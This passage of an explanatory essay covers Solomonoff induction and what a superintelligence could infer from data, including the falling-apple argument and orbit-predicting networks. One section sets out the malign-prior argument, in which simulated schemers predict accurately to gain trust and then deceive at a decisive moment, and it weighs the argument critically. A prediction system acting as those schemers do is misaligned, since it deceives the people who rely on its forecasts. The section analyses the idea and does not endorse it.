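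If the sixth bit is a 0 instead, its surprise is 5.09 bits, because the mixture had given it a probability of only 1/34. The total is now exactly 7 bits. Someone who had believed in the fair coin from the start would have accumulated 6, so the excess is 1 bit, the most that a prior of 1/2 allows. The mixture was ahead of the fair coin after the run of ones, but the 0 put it 1 bit behind.

### The infant brain

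Blaine treats the useful wiring Ashley was born with as a prediction program of 7.5 megabytes, or perhaps 75. The unlimited analyst's list of programs includes an exact copy of it. The derivation above works for any program on the list, whether or not it is the true source, so the mixture's total surprise can exceed the baby's by at most the length of the copy, which is 600 million bits if the program is 75 megabytes. Blaine concludes that after one second of video, the analyst will predict nearly every pixel of the next frame at least as well as a baby would.

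One frame of Ashley's video contains 66 million bits, so 600 million bits is the raw content of about nine frames, or 0.15 seconds. But the baby's advantage on each pixel would be far smaller than the pixel's full 32 bits, so the 600 million bits could last much longer. There are about 124 million pixels in a second of video. The bound therefore allows the analyst to do 4.8 bits worse than the baby on every pixel for the whole of the first second. With a smaller advantage per pixel, the baby could stay ahead for longer:

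| Baby's advantage per pixel | Longest time it could last, 75-megabyte brain | Longest time it could last, 7.5-megabyte brain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 bits | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.5 bits | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| 0.01 bits | 8 minutes | 48 seconds |

The bound alone therefore does not establish Blaine's claim about the first second, at least for the larger brain. The analyst might well learn that fast, because short programs can express the tendency of neighbouring pixels to match, but that would depend on how regular video is, and the theorem assumes nothing about that. The analyst can also regain lost bits wherever it predicts better than the baby and lose them again later, as the mixture did with the six bits above, so they are not permanently gone, as Blaine describes them. Even so, the baby's possible lead is small compared with the data of a lifetime.

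The same reasoning covers anyone whose thinking a computer could simulate, including the imagined civilisation. Blaine applies it to the mathematician Terence Tao, whose simulation he imagines taking a petabyte, or 8 × 10^15 bits. But the guarantee is weak when the stream is shorter than the program needed to simulate the rival. The message in Yudkowsky's story had about four million bits. If the program for the civilisation studying it were longer than that, the civilisation could outpredict a newly started mixture over the entire message. This problem did not arise in the earlier argument that an unlimited analyst does at least as well on average as a limited one, because both analysts had the same prior.

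### The choice of universal machine

A hypothesis that takes 100 bits in one programming language may take 5,000 in another, but the difference between two languages has a limit because a program can translate between them. If an interpreter of c bits lets machine U run programs written for machine V, no hypothesis needs more than c extra bits on U than on V. The limits on total error therefore rise by at most c, which hardly matters over a long enough stream.

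The choice of machine can make an arbitrarily large difference for a short stream. Tom Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if two machines are chosen before the stream is known, the total surprise of the resulting predictors can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the stream becomes. But someone who already has a particular stream can design a machine that gives it almost any probability. Sterkenburg also notes that for any two such predictors, there are infinite sequences on which their forecasts never converge. If a computable source produces the stream, the probability of getting such a sequence is zero.

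In Arbital's dialogue, Ashley suspects that a crank could exploit this freedom. Suppose the stream is 101010..., and the crank insists that each bit has a 99 per cent probability of being a 1. He chooses a machine on which his hypothesis is 1 bit long, while a simple rule that estimates the frequency of ones from past bits takes 200 bits. Each 1 in the stream nearly doubles the odds in favour of the crank's hypothesis, but each 0 divides them by about 50, so the simple rule overtakes it after about 90 bits. To delay this, the crank needs a machine on which every better hypothesis is enormously long. Even if the fair-coin hypothesis were two billion bits long, his belief would fail within a year on a stream of 60 bits per second.

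Blaine concludes that the choice of machine can make a bad starting point conspicuous, though it can't make error impossible. The crank might answer that his machine is simple according to some other machine, and Blaine concedes that he has no absolutely objective priors. Blaine's defence is strongest when the record is long. With only a few hundred bits, two reasonable machines may give different predictions without either looking absurd.

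An analyst who averages over all universal machines instead of choosing one must still choose the weights. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) examines a scheme that gives every universal machine a weight and mixes their predictions. He proves that every such mixture equals the prior of some single universal machine, and that every single machine's prior can be written as such a mixture. Averaging therefore yields the same set of priors as choosing a single machine. For a single stream, the scheme adds nothing to ordinary Solomonoff induction, but it helps when the analyst has many separate sequences from the same source. The earlier sequences shift the weights towards machines that suit the source, and the total excess is at most −log₂ of the right machine's initial weight.

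Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. The derivation of the limit requires only that the true source have a positive weight. If that weight is w instead of 2^(−K(μ)), the excess is at most −log₂ w bits. Blaine offers a partial answer, that every prior must eventually favour simplicity. At most 100 hypotheses can each have a prior of 1 per cent or more, and the same reasoning applies to any smaller threshold, so in an infinite list priors must shrink towards zero as programs get longer. Someone could still give a complicated hypothesis a large prior and rank it above thousands of simpler ones.

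### Background knowledge

Ebtekar and colleagues propose basing much of the choice on the information the observer already has. They give the universal machine a store of background data that any program can consult. If the store contains a text or an interpreter for a language, a program can point to it instead of including it. In their example, a reader with no background data needs the full text of *Hamlet*, a reader with decompression software needs a compressed file, and a reader who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

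This explains how Ashley's record helps predict the next number, 14, after the mysterious box displays 20, 15, 2, 5, 15, 18. A thirty-year record at 4 gigabits per second has about 4 × 10^18 bits, so a program can point to the moment when the first page of the play appeared using about 62 bits. If the record didn't include that moment, a program that predicts the 14 from the play would have to include the text, which takes hundreds of thousands of bits even when compressed.

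When the mixture has background data q, its excess surprise relative to a rival is at most the number of bits the rival's program would save in describing the stream to someone who already had q, plus a small constant. The rival's total length no longer matters, so filling a program with irrelevant material gives it no advantage, but a program that contains next year's sports results could predict them much better than the mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short procedure, even one that uses random numbers, cannot be expected to create a program with such an advantage.

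They use this to distinguish a past observer's lack of data from a lack of computing power. Much of today's software came from mathematical reasoning applied to old data, so an observer in 1960 with infinite computing power could in principle have derived it. They suggest that even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the design behind current language models. Neither observer could have derived the measurements later telescopes would make, or unpredictable changes in art and politics.

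Background data can also enter as an earlier part of the stream, and the result may be different. Suppose the earlier data are a long run of zeros. If they are in the stream, the mixture has been updated on each of them and assigns a probability close to 1 to the next bit being 0. If they are only in the store, the analyst is making its first forecast and has to allow for hypotheses that treat the new data as a fresh start, so the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed minimum however long the run is. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, everything Ashley has seen belongs to the stream, and the store is empty.

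### Uncomputability and Putnam's argument

No computer can carry out the procedure exactly. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually return an answer and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can decide this. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that shows the problem is not limited to Solomonoff's formula. He was criticizing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a formal logic of inductive reasoning.

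Every computable predictor fails to learn some computable stream. For any given predictor, one such stream starts with a 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of 1/2 or less, and with a 0 otherwise. Every later bit is chosen the same way. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so it accumulates at least one bit of surprise at every step. Yet a program that contains the predictor and a few extra lines can print the stream without error. A method that learns every computable pattern, as Solomonoff induction does, therefore cannot be computable.

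A computer can approach M(x) steadily from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's contribution as soon as the program delivers it. But a forecast is a ratio of such totals, so it can move in either direction as the computer continues. Sterkenburg proves that no other method can approach the forecasts steadily from below. If one could, we could start a stream of ones and insert a 0 once the method established that the probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2. This would happen eventually, because "all ones" is a computable pattern. We could then continue with ones until the probability again exceeded 1/2, insert another 0, and so on. The resulting stream would be computable but would surprise the predictor infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that Solomonoff induction learns every computable stream.

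A computer can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right forecast, but nobody can tell whether the latest estimate is better than the one before. If predictors of this weaker kind count as possible methods, Putnam's construction works against them too, with a more powerful machine generating the stream. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises for still more powerful predictors, and concludes that no prediction method is truly universal.

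The unlimited analyst can therefore match every computable rival up to a fixed number of bits, but it isn't the best conceivable predictor. A machine able to calculate the mixture's own forecasts could generate a stream that the mixture always gets wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that such a stream is unlikely to turn up because, to calculate the forecasts accurately enough, the machine would have to wait for the slowest programs that ever finish. Some of these run for longer than anything in our universe could wait. Among the simplest kind of computers, the slowest machine with five internal states to finish takes 47,176,870 steps. One with six states is known to take more steps than a tower of exponents, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, that is 65,536 levels high.

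Sven Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the standard replies to two objections are in tension. Defenders often answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that differences between machines disappear with enough data, and the objection about uncomputability by saying that computers can approximate the ideal. But the proof that the differences disappear applies to the ideal predictors, and two computable approximations may disagree forever. Advice to approximate the ideal also rules out very little, because, as Sterkenburg notes, any computable method is an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and time limit.

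These are serious objections to using Solomonoff induction as a guide for building predictors, but the limits on its error hold even if nobody can run it. As a measure of data, a simpler definition may even be better. Sterkenburg points out that if computability doesn't matter, one could mix only the hypotheses that always return proper probabilities. The unlimited analyst could identify them all, and the same derivation would apply.

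### Streams that no program describes

The limit on total error disappears only if the source's probabilities follow no computable rule, because then no program can describe the source and K(μ) is infinite. Randomness alone doesn't have this effect. No program can print an infinite record of fair coin tosses, but the source has a very short description, "give each side a probability of one half", and the mixture learns it quickly. Whether nature contains sources with uncomputable probabilities is an open question, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate.

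Step 1 of the derivation also holds for every possible string when a computable predictor replaces the true source. So even in an uncomputable world, no human or civilisation whose reasoning is computable could still outpredict the mixture by more than the length of its own description. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method can.

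This defence requires probabilistic forecasts. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if the analyst must instead predict each bit as 0 or 1, and is scored on the number of correct predictions, a stream built by Putnam's method could make every prediction wrong. On the same stream, either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. With probabilities the analyst can hedge, and its loss on such a stream stays close to one bit per step, which is the loss under the fair-coin hypothesis.

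### Hypotheses that contain schemers

Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, raised a stranger objection. Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise running time, so a short program loses no weight for simulating an entire universe with simple laws, even for long enough that intelligent life evolves there, and longer. The inhabitants might work out that reasoners elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make decisions, and that one hypothesis in the mixture is "simulate this universe and read the bits written in that conspicuous place". They could then write accurate predictions of someone else's stream in that place, which would preserve the hypothesis's weight, and switch to a false prediction when it served their interests. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) works out the argument in more detail.

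Whether it succeeds depends largely on which program is shorter. An honest hypothesis about a camera's output has to include the laws of our universe and specify where the camera is. Physics doesn't single out the camera's location, so specifying it could take many bits. The schemers can choose a place in their own universe that is easy to specify, but they have to work out which of countless possible streams to imitate, and that choice also adds to the program's length. Christiano's supporters think the schemers would save bits by concentrating on streams that influence important decisions. Nobody has calculated these lengths.

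The limit on total error restricts what the schemers could achieve, though one confident error at the right moment may be all they need. Suppose their hypotheses hold 1,023/1,024 of the posterior and the true one holds the rest. When they switch to a false prediction, the mixture still gives the actual outcome at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, so the excess surprise is at most 10 bits. If the false prediction was confident, the schemers lose nearly all their weight at once.

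Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the objection more seriously, with many reservations. He traces it to Solomonoff induction giving no special weight to worlds in which something is computing its predictions. A real reasoner knows that it is part of the world it predicts. Ashley makes a related complaint in Arbital's dialogue, where she wonders whether an analyst that treats the world as a source of observations on the other side of a wall could understand that dropping an anvil on its head would destroy it. Blaine replies that the mixture also contains programs that reason the way she prefers, and that they gain weight if they predict better.

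A commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail once someone tries to state it formally, and notes that Solomonoff induction can't run in our universe, so any real system would use an approximation, to which the argument might not apply. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks a more general version of the argument works without Solomonoff induction. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists further contributions, including one by Charlie Steiner from 2022 that accepts that the prior is malign but says this is "not a big deal."

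The schemers have a motive only if somebody acts on the forecasts. They have little to gain here, because Solomonoff induction serves only as a measure of the information in a stream, and nobody can run it. If their hypotheses still carried much weight, the mixture's probabilities would be a distorted measure of what a short stream reveals, and correcting the distortion would require a different prior.

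## How much observations can tell, with the falling apple as example

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky agrees with the objection that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much about the world, and he names three limits. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. And a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it is uncorrelated. But he argues that a limit can still be very high, like the power output of a supernova, which is finite but far more than a flame-resistant suit could withstand.

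All three limits have short proofs. Together with a fourth limit, the data-processing inequality, they help test the story's most disputed claim, that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

### One bit and half the probability

Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of q predict that the next bit will be a 1, and the rest predict a 0. With probability q the bit is a 1, which eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a 0, and these have a total probability of 1 − q. With probability 1 − q the bit is a 0, which eliminates a total of q. The expected loss is therefore

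q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q) = 1/2 − (1 − 2q)²/2.

A square cannot be negative, so the loss is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when q is 1/2. The same formula covers hypotheses that give probabilities instead of definite predictions, with q as the average probability of a 1. After a 1, a total weight of q remains, so the loss is again 1 − q.

A single surprising bit can eliminate far more than half of the probability. If q, the probability of a 1, is 0.99, a 0 eliminates 99 per cent, but this happens only one time in a hundred, so the expected loss is just under 2 per cent. The analyst can also eliminate weight without learning anything. If every hypothesis treats the next bit as a fair coin toss, all the weights halve and the posteriors stay the same.

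A reasoner needs about 30 bits of data to reduce a billion equally likely hypotheses to one if each bit eliminates half of those remaining, and about 72 bits if each eliminates only a quarter. The less efficient reasoner needs about 2.4 times as much data, however many hypotheses there are at the start.

This limit alone does not refute the claim about the apple. Three uncompressed frames of Ashley's video contain about 200 million bits, and she estimates that the laws of physics take a few kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits. It is harder to say how many of those 200 million bits relate to gravity.

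### Redundant and irrelevant data

If a program can recover a message exactly from its compressed version, anyone who has one version can produce the other. Both therefore carry the same information about anything else, and a compressed version of k bits carries at most k bits of information on average. For example, sending each of 1,000 bits three times takes 3,000 bits but conveys at most 1,000 bits of information.

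In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a long critique of the story's claim, a computational physicist who writes as titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on provides little more information than a Game Boy camera would. Video of a falling apple is a less extreme case, but titotal asks what the 21st frame adds to the first 20.

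Recording the same event more than once adds information if the measurements are noisy. Several clerks who record the same coin toss, each with independent errors, are more useful than one. But noise also makes a file harder to compress, so a large compressed file may be mostly noise. The compressed size is an upper limit on how much the file reveals about the world, and it is often far above the actual amount.

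The limit on irrelevant data follows from the rule for calculating posteriors. Let X be the quantity of interest, and suppose that the bit b has the same probability whatever the value of X. Then

P(X = x | b) = P(X = x) P(b | X = x) / P(b) = P(X = x),

because the last two probabilities are equal. The posterior is the same as the prior.

"No correlation" has to mean full independence here. Suppose X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the bit is 1 exactly when X is 0. The ordinary correlation between them is zero, but if the bit is 1, X must be 0. Bits may also be informative together even if each is useless alone. If someone encrypts a message by flipping some of its bits according to a random key of the same length, neither the encrypted text nor the key alone carries any information about the message, but anyone who has both can read it.

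Yudkowsky adds that a bit is uninformative about something only if the correlation between them is zero across all the worlds the analyst thinks possible. With infinite computing power, one could simulate every simple universe in which stars flicker in the observed order, and a bit with even the slightest correlation to some feature of those universes would be informative. Exact independence may therefore be rare. But a weak correlation carries very little information. If a bit matches a hidden fair coin toss with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is small, the mutual information is about 2.9ε² bits. If ε is 0.001 and the errors are independent, it takes at least about 350,000 such bits to supply one bit of information about the toss.

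### Why analysis cannot add information

Cleverer analysis cannot overcome these limits. Let S be some fact about the source, D the data, and A the result of an analysis that uses only D, perhaps with some random numbers of its own. The data-processing inequality states that

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; D),

where I is mutual information. The proof counts the information that D and A together carry about S in two ways:

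1. Starting with the data, the total is I(S; D) plus whatever A adds for someone who already has D. Since A depends on S only through D, it adds nothing, and the total is I(S; D).
2. Starting with the analysis, the total is I(S; A) plus whatever D adds for someone who already has A. This addition cannot be negative.
3. The two totals are equal, so I(S; A) cannot exceed I(S; D).

The notes of the clerk who misreports one fair coin toss in ten carry 0.53 bits about each toss. If an assistant copies the notes and also makes an error one time in ten, the copies are wrong 18 per cent of the time and carry only 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would preserve the 0.53 bits, but no analysis of the notes could extract more information about the toss.

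Analysis often seems to extract more information than the data contain, either because it makes the information usable, as when someone breaks a cipher, or because the analyst brings knowledge from elsewhere. For example, software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face may draw eyelashes because it has learned from other photographs what eyelashes usually look like. The blurred photograph may contain no information about that person's eyelashes.

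A webcam already processes the light from an apple, reducing its whole spectrum to three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Different spectra can produce the same three numbers, and then only the prior can make one more probable than another. Some readers of titotal's post hoped that a superintelligence could work out the spectrum of sunlight and infer quantum physics from it. titotal replied that three numbers are not enough to reconstruct a spectrum. Another reader doubted that an ordinary camera would capture spectral lines above its own noise.

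### What the claim about the apple means

Yudkowsky wrote that after seeing three frames of a falling apple, a superintelligence would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He added that it might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. Considering a theory, ranking it high and confirming it are different things.

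An analyst considers a theory if the theory is among its hypotheses. Before any frame arrives, Solomonoff induction already includes programs that calculate the consequences of general relativity, so the claim that an unlimited analyst would consider the theory is true but trivial. The claim is more interesting for a superintelligence with finite resources, which has to choose what to think about. Yudkowsky argues that a good enough mathematician could arrive at the idea without the physics, since Bernhard Riemann had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. One of titotal's readers added that a superintelligence could consider far more hypotheses at once than the three or four that a person can.

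An analyst ranks a theory high if its posterior probability is large compared with those of its rivals. The data confirm the theory if they are much more probable under it than under its rivals. A theory with a high prior probability can rank high without any confirmation.

titotal takes Yudkowsky to be making a claim about ranking: that three frames would give Newtonian gravity a high probability, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a fairly high one. titotal accepts that a superintelligence might invent the equations while playing with mathematics, but a monkey at a typewriter could produce them too, and neither would have deduced them from the pictures. The two writers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's sentence, read literally, requires only that the superintelligence consider the theory.

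### What the frames can measure

Suppose that a camera takes 60 frames per second, and that each frame gives the apple's position with a random error of 0.1 mm. If the picture is 1,080 pixels high and covers one metre, this is about a tenth of a pixel, so the measurement is a good one. With positions y₁, y₂ and y₃ and an interval τ of 1/60 second, the acceleration is

a = (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃) / τ².

The squares of independent errors add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient, so the error in the bracket is √(1 + 4 + 1) × 0.1 mm. Dividing by τ² gives an error of 0.88 m/s² in the acceleration. The analyst therefore gets about 9.8 ± 0.9 m/s², which rules out steady motion.

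A parabola can be drawn exactly through any three points, so the analyst cannot use three frames to test whether the acceleration is constant. The video also doesn't give the apple's actual size or the time between frames, so the analyst can say only that the apple's movement from one frame to the next grows by about 3 per cent of its diameter.

Newton's theory differs from constant acceleration in making gravity weaker higher up. If R is the Earth's radius, gravity decreases by 2g/R for each metre of height, or about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ m/s². To look for this, the analyst could film apples falling one metre, which takes about 27 frames. For N frames, the error in the acceleration is

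(σ / τ²) √(720 / (N(N² − 1)(N² − 4))),

where σ is the error in each position. This gives 0.88 m/s² for three frames and 0.0026 m/s² for 27. Averaging n falls divides the error by √n. For the error in the difference between two heights one metre apart to be as small as the difference itself, the analyst needs about 1.4 million falls, or nearly 40 million frames, at each height. A convincing result, with an error three times smaller, would take nine times as many. With clips of only three frames, even the weaker result would take about 160 billion clips at each height.

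The table applies the same standard to other effects. All its figures assume independent errors.

| Effect | Size in m/s² | One-metre falls needed | Filming time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple's acceleration | 9.8 | Three frames of one fall | 1/30 second |
| Weaker gravity one metre higher | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 million at each height | One week at each height |
| Einstein's correction to Newton's value | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 140 billion | 2,000 years |
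| Two 100-gram apples, half a metre apart, approaching each other | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 65 million years |

Einstein's correction is less than one part in a billion. An analyst who didn't already know the Earth's mass and radius to that precision would mistake the correction for a tiny difference in the mass.

The last row concerns one of titotal's main objections. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no sign of approaching each other. The force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times as strong.

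### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging more measurements reduces errors that vary independently from one measurement to the next, but not an error that all the measurements share. titotal points out that two apples alter the flow of air around each other, which might push them slightly together. If so, more video would let the analyst measure the combined effect of air and gravity more precisely, but not separate the two.

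The comparison between two heights has a similar problem. An apple displaces air that weighs about 0.15 per cent as much as the apple does, and the air's buoyancy reduces its acceleration by the same fraction. If the air at the upper height is one degree warmer, it is about 0.3 per cent less dense, which changes the apple's acceleration by about 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s². That is sixteen times the difference the analyst is looking for. With forty million frames, the analyst could measure the total difference precisely, but the result would mainly reflect the difference in air density.

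Real measurements of gravity from video show both kinds of error. In *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?*, Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo (2026) filmed ten balls falling two metres at 120 frames per second, then discarded frames to imitate slower cameras. At 60 frames per second, their results varied by 0.28 m/s² from fall to fall. Assuming errors of 0.1 mm, the formula above predicts a variation of only about 0.001 m/s².

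Reducing the rate from 120 to 10 frames per second increased the variation only from 0.22 to 0.34 m/s². If the errors in each frame were independent, the variation should have nearly tripled. Ten falls allow only a rough comparison, but much of the error was probably shared by all the frames of a fall.

In their second experiment, eight recordings of a pendulum agreed with each other much better, varying by only about 0.035 m/s². But their average was 9.93 m/s², 1.2 per cent above the reference value of 9.81, and it was almost the same at every frame rate. Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo list possible causes, including the pendulum's length and the approximation that its swings are small. The approximation can't be the cause, because for swings of 10 degrees it makes the result about 0.4 per cent too low. An error of 6 mm in the 50 cm length would be enough to explain the difference.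 A million more recordings of the same pendulum would give about the same wrong average.

### Different laws for the same fall

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to all the data in question. The posterior odds between two hypotheses are

prior odds × P(data | first hypothesis) / P(data | second hypothesis).

If the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change, even for an analyst with unlimited computing power.

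Such pairs are easy to find when there is only one camera. An apple twice as large, twice as far away and falling with twice the acceleration produces the same images. titotal lists several alternatives to Newtonian gravity. The camera might be aboard a steadily accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or attract objects through some unseen property similar to electric charge. Or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation, by contrast, requires an object outside the picture that is some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than the apple, with its centre millions of metres away.

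Constant acceleration, Newton's theory and Einstein's theory make almost identical predictions for the falling apple. During three frames, an apple released from rest falls about 5 mm. Because gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple falls, Newton's theory puts it 1.6 × 10⁻¹² metres lower than constant acceleration does, roughly a sixtieth of the width of an atom. If the position measurements have errors of 0.1 mm, they provide on average about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits of evidence for Newton's theory over constant acceleration, and even less for Einstein's theory over Newton's.

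Even a perfect measurement of how quickly gravity weakens with height near the Earth's surface would not determine how gravity depends on distance. If gravity decreases with the nth power of the distance from the Earth's centre, it falls by ng/R per metre, where g is gravity at the surface and R is the Earth's radius. An inverse-square law with the true radius therefore gives the same change as a simple inverse law with half that radius. To distinguish them, the analyst would need measurements over a wide range of distances, or independent information about the size of the Earth.

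Whether two theories are observationally equivalent depends on the data. Astronomical data can separate Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. As titotal notes, a video of an apple contains no astronomical data unless the sky is in the background.

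titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass pictured in the post are computer graphics. The programs that made them contain neither Newton's law of gravitation nor Einstein's. An analyst who confidently inferred either law from these pictures would have been wrong about the scene, even if the law holds in the world where the programmers live.

### Whether general relativity would rank high

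The fall barely distinguishes the theories, so their ranking depends on the prior and on whatever else the picture shows. The comments on titotal's post are largely about which theory a simplicity prior would favour.

titotal argues that Newton's formula, F = Gm₁m₂/r², takes fewer symbols than Einstein's equations and is much easier to calculate with. A programmer simulating an apple in a room would use neither and would simply write F = mg. One commenter replied that ease of calculation matters for a prior that penalises running time, but not for Solomonoff's. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

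R_μν − ½R g_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν.

Each symbol stands for a lot of geometry, which a program would have to spell out. But the commenter suspected that the comparison was biased towards Newton, because it counted the code needed to describe curved space but not the code needed to describe flat space.

titotal conceded that general relativity may have been the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. Someone with three frames would have none of this. The commenter, for his part, declined to defend the claim about three frames. Neither of them counted the bits that each theory needs on a particular universal machine, so the comparison between Newton and Einstein remains open. But both theories are longer than "everything in view accelerates downwards at the same rate", which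 predicts the fall equally well.

Another commenter thought an analyst could infer relativity from the fact that apples exist. In this view, a purely Newtonian world would not contain apples or grass, because they depend on chemistry, nuclear reactions and a finite speed of light. The analyst could work out which simple laws lead to life, and these would include relativity and quantum mechanics. titotal answered that the computer-rendered apple needed no chemistry. Others replied that somebody still had to build the computer and design the apple, so a complete hypothesis must explain where the picture came from.

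This argument applies to an unlimited analyst, which can work out the consequences of simple laws all the way up to apples and cameras. A finite superintelligence would need a shortcut.

One commenter pointed out that even the unlimited analyst's program must specify more than the laws: it also needs a planet, an apple, a camera, and how the camera turns light into pixels. These bridge rules probably take many more bits than the laws, so the analyst might prefer more complicated laws that connect more simply to the pixels. Another commenter guessed that the bridge rules and local conditions would fit into about a megabyte, while the images supply a couple of megabytes.

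If so, a physical hypothesis starts eight million bits behind a crude description of coloured shapes, and can make up the difference only by predicting the pixels better. Shadows, reflections and the texture of the apple's skin might make this possible, but nobody has done the calculation. Even if the physical hypothesis does come out ahead, the apple's fall provides almost no evidence for one theory of gravity over another.

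A superintelligence would therefore plausibly consider general relativity, but no one has proven that it would rank the theory high, and three frames certainly could not confirm it. Some readers proposed light as a better starting point than the fall, because the apple's sheen might lead to Maxwell's equations, then to special relativity, and then to general relativity. The last steps resemble Einstein's route, but the first would have to rely on a camera that records only three colour channels.

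### Networks that predict orbits

Orbits are a cleaner test of whether a good predictor has found the underlying law. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network would also progress from describing orbits to finding the force that explains them.

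Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next position of each planet. On systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They used a small sample of correct answers because they assumed that a network that already used Newton's law would need few examples.

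The forces it gave were inaccurate. The researchers searched for formulas that matched its answers and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass, with no dependence on distance. When they gave a simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers. Repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass did not help.

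Little in the training data distinguished Newton's laws from Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues generated each path from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on one another. On such data, a predictor that continues ellipses and one that calculates forces make the same predictions. The test therefore showed which regularities this network had learned, but little about what an ideal analyst could infer.

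In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that they could get either description, the ellipse or the force, by changing how much of the past the network used. They replaced the earlier experiment's 7,000 position bins per coordinate with continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. When the network could use the last 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

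Two positions are enough in the simulation because every star has the same mass. The current position determines the force, and the difference between the two positions gives the velocity. The network with the longer memory predicted better because noise affects predictions from a whole arc of an orbit less than predictions from two neighbouring points. Choosing the network that predicted more accurately would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's description.

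Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the 2025 test damaged what it was meant to measure. The additional training changed the whole network and used only examples with stars of the same mass. When they repeated the experiment, the network's internal record of speed and distance became weaker. They then left a trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its internal activity. The formula's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 after full retraining. A search for an equation behind the estimates found an inverse-square term, along with terms that did not belong.

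This result weakens the conclusion that the network had learned nothing like Newton's law. But the researchers fitted the linear formula to correct forces, so they supplied the concept they were looking for. And even if researchers can read the force from a network's activity, the network may not use it to predict orbits. Its average error was still about 25 per cent.

Other work from 2026 also separates prediction from explanation. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained on simulated orbits developed internal frequencies that varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, very close to the −3/2 of Kepler's law of periods. This again matches Kepler's law, which describes the orbits without explaining them. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum.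 Some that learned from images performed well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. One cause was poor estimates of velocity, which a single image does not directly record.

The review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) sums up the orbit experiments by stating that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence". It contrasts them with networks built to represent bodies and the forces between pairs of them. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained such a network on 30 years of trajectories of the real Sun, planets and large moons. It recovered the bodies' masses and a force law equivalent to Newton's. The researchers had built in part of the answer, but their data were also more informative. Real planets and moons pull on one another, so their paths depart slightly from perfect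 ellipses, which Newton's laws predict but Kepler's don't.

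## Data gathered by someone else's choices

An analyst who has only a finished record cannot run experiments, such as moving a planet or dropping a heavier apple. This is why Ashley has doubts about predicting from her sensory record. She says computer scientists distinguish between learning from data one did not choose and learning by asking particular questions, which can be much faster.

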